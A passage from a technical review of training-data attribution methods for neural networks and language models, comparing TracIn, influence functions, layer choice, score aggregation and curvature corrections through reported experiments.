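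If the steps are small, TracIn scores sum approximately to the fall in test loss. Dividing by the length of each example's gradient removes this property, so summing renormalised scores over a group doesn't estimate the group's effect. The corrected scores are also a poor choice for finding wrong labels, since high self-influence is the usual sign of a wrong label and ℓ-relative influence divides by the square root of self-influence.

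Relative influence requires computing the product H⁻¹gᵢ for every training example, whereas ordinary influence scores need only one such product per test example. The cosine and renormalised scores need only the gradient lengths for their correction.

With relative influence, the top-five lists for CIFAR-10 contained 26,430 different training images on average, and the network gave those images a mean probability of 0.928. The lists are clearly more varied, but that doesn't show they are right, because 10,000 lists filled at random from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would contain about 31,600 different images.

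### The cancellation ratio

The choice of layers can matter as much as the correction for length. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that, even with the same architecture and dataset, some attacks that plant malicious training examples showed up clearly in a network's last layer and others only in its first. All three methods often use only the last layer.

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued that the last layer is a bad choice for text classifiers because its gradients largely cancel. For a set of weights W, they define the cancellation ratio as

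C(W) = Σ ηᵢ‖∇L(z, cᵢ)‖ / Σ ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ‖.

The numerator sums the lengths of the gradients with respect to W over all training examples and checkpoints, and the denominator sums how far the weights moved between checkpoints. A high ratio means that the examples' gradients were large but mostly cancelled out. Yeh and colleagues reason that weights that barely moved cannot have changed the test loss much, yet their gradients still add large amounts to every score.

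The first weight of the three-point model shows how this happens. At the start, the gradients from A and B are −9 and −12, which add up to −21, so nothing cancels. At the solution, they are 3 and −6. Their sizes add up to 9, but the gradients themselves add up to −3, which the penalty cancels.

The argument also has a problem at an exact minimum, where the individual gradients remain but cancel completely in every layer, so the weights stop moving. Influence functions are derived at such a point, yet removing an example still changes the model because the remaining gradients no longer cancel.

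Yeh and colleagues' first evidence came from a small convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four topics. The network had 102 bias parameters, compared with about 21,000 weights outside the word embeddings. The summed gradient lengths were larger for the biases than for the weights, although the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved its results in the deletion test: removing the top proponents lowered the prediction for the true class by 0.065 instead of 0.036, and removing the top opponents raised it by 0.046 instead of 0.011. (The paper's text swaps the labels of these two measures, but its table has them the right way round.)

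They then computed TracIn for each layer separately. Similarity here means the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples.

| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Similarity | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
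| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | – | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers had less cancellation and gave better rankings. With the last layer, removing supposed opponents made the prediction worse. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to late layers using features that many examples share, which makes the examples' gradients similar even when the texts have little in common. But four layers of one small network are weak evidence for a general rule, and the first layer was hardly better than all the layers together.

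### TracIn on word embeddings

These results led Yeh and colleagues to propose TracIn-WE, which computes TracIn on the word embeddings alone, the layer that turns each word into a vector. BERT-base has 23 million embedding parameters, but the gradient of one text is zero for every word that the text doesn't contain. The product of two gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the words w that both texts contain:

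Σ ∇L(z)·∇L(t), with gradients taken for the embedding of w.

This is more than a count of shared words, because backpropagation carries information from all the layers above into the gradient. Yeh and colleagues give the example of "not" in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The product of the word's gradients in two sentence pairs was 0.34 when it negated a similar statement and the pairs had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when one text used "not only" instead of a plain negation. Texts with no ordinary words in common can still influence each other through the special markers that the model adds at the start and end of every text.

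The sum also shows which words connect two texts. One training comment scored −9.2 on a toxic test comment, and "lazy" contributed −7.6 of that. The same training comment scored −3.45 on another toxic comment, with −3.12 coming from "end".

The main comparison used the deletion test with fine-tuned language models. For the toxic comments, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training examples and retrained ten times for each setting. This required 8,000 retrainings per method, because there were 40 test comments and separate runs for proponents and opponents. The table gives the average change in the prediction for the true class. The word-overlap baseline replaces the feature similarity in last-layer TracIn with a standard measure of shared vocabulary.

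| Task and model | Removed | Influence functions, last layer | Representer points | TracIn, last layer | Word overlap | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | Proponents | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| | Opponents | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | Proponents | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| | Opponents | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
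| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | Proponents | −0.011 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |
| | Opponents | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 |

Influence functions, representer points and TracIn all had weak effects with BERT when they used the last layer, and they differed much less from each other than from TracIn-WE. The choice of layer mattered far more here than whether the score contained an inverse Hessian.

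Yeh and colleagues report that TracIn-WE did 4 to 10 times better than the other methods. That fits the BERT results, but with RoBERTa it did only 2.7 times better than last-layer influence functions for proponents and 1.4 times better for opponents. With BERT, the word-overlap baseline also beat every last-layer method on these two tasks, so part of the gain came from matching vocabulary. Word overlap didn't work on MNLI, where one negation can reverse the answer. On that task, removing the proponents chosen by a version of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients lowered the prediction by 0.198, and removing the opponents it chose raised the prediction by 0.169.

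To test texts that share few words, Yeh and colleagues ranked only the 5,000 toxic-comment training examples with the least overlap. TracIn-WE still came first, but its effects shrank to −0.018 and 0.026. They also had to keep the embeddings fixed during training, because otherwise removing examples chosen by any of the methods left the prediction unchanged. They caution that their findings about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

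### Middle layers and votes

Later experiments on larger models support the warning about the last layer but not the preference for the first. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark and fine-tuned four models with low-rank adapters. They scored each training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated every configuration with ten seeds.

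Cancellation was again lowest in the embeddings. In Mistral 7B, the mean ratio was 3.5 in the embeddings, about 16 to 18 in the attention layers and 20.5 in the classification head, the final layer that outputs the class scores. But the ratio hardly predicted which layers worked well. Its rank correlation with accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3 for the reported layer groups.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a weight with high cancellation can increase the gap between the scores of a clean and a mislabelled example. If the gradients of the two examples on some weight are +1 and −1, they cancel completely, but their opposite signs distinguish the examples. The theorem guarantees this effect only for at least one validation example, so it doesn't show that such weights usually help.

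They compared plain gradient products (which they call TracIn), cosine similarity and DataInf, which simplifies the inverse Hessian. The table lists the layers, numbered from 0, where each method did best. Where the paper's main text reports a win rate, the table includes it in brackets. The win rate summarises how often a configuration beat the others on the same task and seed.

| Model | DataInf | Cosine | Gradient products |
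|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 18–23 (0.70) | 12–17 (0.56) | Embeddings (0.51) |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0–6 and 7–13 | 7–13 | 7–13 |
| Mistral 7B | 8–15 (0.71) | 0–7 and 8–15 | 0–7 |

DataInf was best or joint best on every model, and cosine similarity often beat plain dot products. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15 per cent higher than the worst layer, which was usually the classification head. Vitel and Chhabra recommend middle attention layers, but the layers they call "middle" range from the first half of Mistral 7B and Qwen to the last quarter of RoBERTa-Large.

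On the fourth model, Llama-3.2 1B, no configuration beat removing examples at random. The best, DataInf on layers 4 to 7, only matched random removal's win rate of 0.64. The mislabeled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so many of them were ranked among the most helpful. Large gradients would produce this pattern, since they make both positive and negative scores extreme.

Vitel and Chhabra then changed how they combined the scores. Averaging lets one validation example or layer with large gradients outweigh the rest. They tried two alternatives, both of which also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong:

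- **Rank:** rank the training examples separately for each validation example and layer, then add up the ranks.
- **Vote:** for each validation example and layer, give k votes to the lowest-scored training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes are removed.

Voting raised DataInf's win rate on layers 0 to 7 of Mistral 7B from 0.69 to 0.84. It also raised the rank of the classification head's gradient products from 12th to joint first on Mistral 7B, and from 10th to second on RoBERTa-Large. This last layer must therefore have contained much of the needed information, which averaging had hidden.

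Voting made the cosine worse on Mistral 7B. This is plausible because the cosine already removes the differences in gradient length that voting protects against. But voting doesn't replace the cosine, because it only stops a validation example with a long gradient from dominating. A training example with a long gradient can still come near the top or bottom of every separate ranking.

Vitel and Chhabra removed 30 per cent of the data and measured accuracy on a whole test set. Yeh and colleagues removed at most 100 examples at a time from BERT's training data for most tasks and measured the effect on one prediction, so the newer experiments don't directly refute theirs. Someone explaining a single prediction has little reason to average over a validation set, but could still combine the rankings from several layers by vote.

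### Poor results on large language models

Like the Llama result, the experiments in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) show a failure on language models with billions of parameters. They compared LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient products on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with low-rank adapters. There were three tasks: finding harmful training data, matching outputs to training examples of the same class, and finding examples that contain a backdoor trigger, a planted phrase that changes the model's behaviour.

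According to Vitel and Chhabra's summary, all of these did poorly. The paper attributes this to errors in the approximate inverse, uncertain convergence, and a weak relation between changes in the parameters and changes in behaviour. A better inverse could fix only the first problem, and the last affects plain gradient products just as much. Vitel and Chhabra point out that the experiments used default settings and averaged over all layers. Their own results suggest that using other layers and voting could help, but those results come from noisy GLUE labels rather than these three tasks.

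### Putting part of the curvature back

Several methods for language models start from gradient products and then add back some of the information in the Hessian. LESS does this separately for each parameter by dividing by Adam's √vⱼ, where vⱼ is a rough measure of the curvature. This is only a partial substitute for H⁻¹, because it ignores interactions between parameters and divides by the square root of the curvature estimate rather than the estimate itself.

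Two other methods from 2024, LoGRA and TrackStar, first compress the gradients by random projection. They then approximate the Hessian one layer at a time by GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is the compressed gradient of one training example and λ is the damping. GᵀG contains the summed products of pairs of gradient entries as well as the summed squares, so it captures interactions that Adam's divisors leave out. TrackStar also changes the normalisation and is designed for tracing facts to training text.

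The inverse becomes a bottleneck as the compressed gradients get longer, since GᵀG has one row and one column per entry. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients are largest. If V contains those directions and Σ their singular values (the square roots of the curvatures), the score becomes

(1/λ) gₜ·gᵢ − (1/λ²) (Vᵀgₜ)ᵀ(Σ⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹(Vᵀgᵢ).

The first term is a plain gradient product, and the second corrects it along the r chosen directions. A chosen direction with singular value σ has weight 1/(σ² + λ), as in a damped influence function, while every other direction has weight 1/λ. With r = 0, only the gradient product remains, and the ranking is the same as TracIn's at the final checkpoint. Raising r moves the ranking towards the one influence functions give.

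The three-point example shows what can go wrong when r is small. The data contribute curvatures of 6 and 2, and the penalty adds damping of 1. Correcting only the steeper direction gives weights of 1/7 and 1 instead of 1/7 and 1/3. The scores of A, B and C are then −1.86, −0.29 and 6. C comes first, as it should, but B becomes an opponent because the calculation omits the data's curvature in the second direction and includes only the damping. LoRIF's public code includes an optional correction that assigns an average curvature to the directions it leaves out.

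### How much the correction adds

Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small isolate the effect of the curvature correction, because plain gradient products and LoGRA can use the same stored gradients. They retrained the model from scratch on 100 random halves of WikiText-103, five times each, and computed the LDS for 487 test sequences.

| Score | Gradient storage | Time for all test sequences | LDS |
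|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient products | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 575 GiB | 241 s | 0.262 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, high storage | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoRIF, low storage | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| EK-FAC | None | 20 hours | 0.394 |

Adding curvature raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312, a far larger gain than Nautival measured with Traceprop. One possible reason is that Traceprop records gradients during training, whereas Li and colleagues used only the finished model. Early gradients may supply some of the information that a Hessian would otherwise add to the final gradients.

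Heavy compression can cancel much of the gain. LoGRA's LDS falls from 0.312 to 0.214 when the compressed gradients are cut to a quarter of their length, and to 0.137 when they are cut to a sixteenth. LoRIF can use longer gradients because it stores each layer's gradient as the product of two thin matrices, but this loses information too. In one setting, storing the gradients in full gave an LDS of 0.353 and took about 2,300 GiB, while the most compact factorisation gave 0.207 and took 17 GiB.

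Retraining OLMo-3-7B on many subsets would take too much computation, so Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead. They took the eight training examples ranked highest for a test example, trained the model on them for one step, and measured how much more probable the test output became. LoGRA scored 0.546 per cent and plain gradient products 0.411 per cent, again with the same stored gradients. This is slightly surprising, because the plain product is the first-order prediction of a single gradient step's effect. Noise from the compression, or a step too large for the first-order approximation, may explain it.

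Li and colleagues also tested leave-one-out retraining. They trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 examples and measured the effects of removing 50 of them, one at a time, using 50 seeds for each to reduce the noise. The average rank correlation with the true effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. Influence-style scores can thus predict the effect of a single example to some extent when the training set is small, but these two results don't isolate the effect of the curvature.

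Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues asked whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence scores. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the training time, depth and width. They moved step by step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC and found that better approximations consistently gave better scores. The networks' small size made this controlled comparison possible, but it also makes the result weaker evidence about language models.

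Using curvature adds little computation once the gradients are stored. For OLMo-3-7B, computing and compressing the gradients of 2.2 million training examples took about 68 hours, and inverting the curvature matrices took another 13.5 minutes. Scoring all the training examples for 1,000 test outputs took 782 seconds with curvature and 781 seconds without it.
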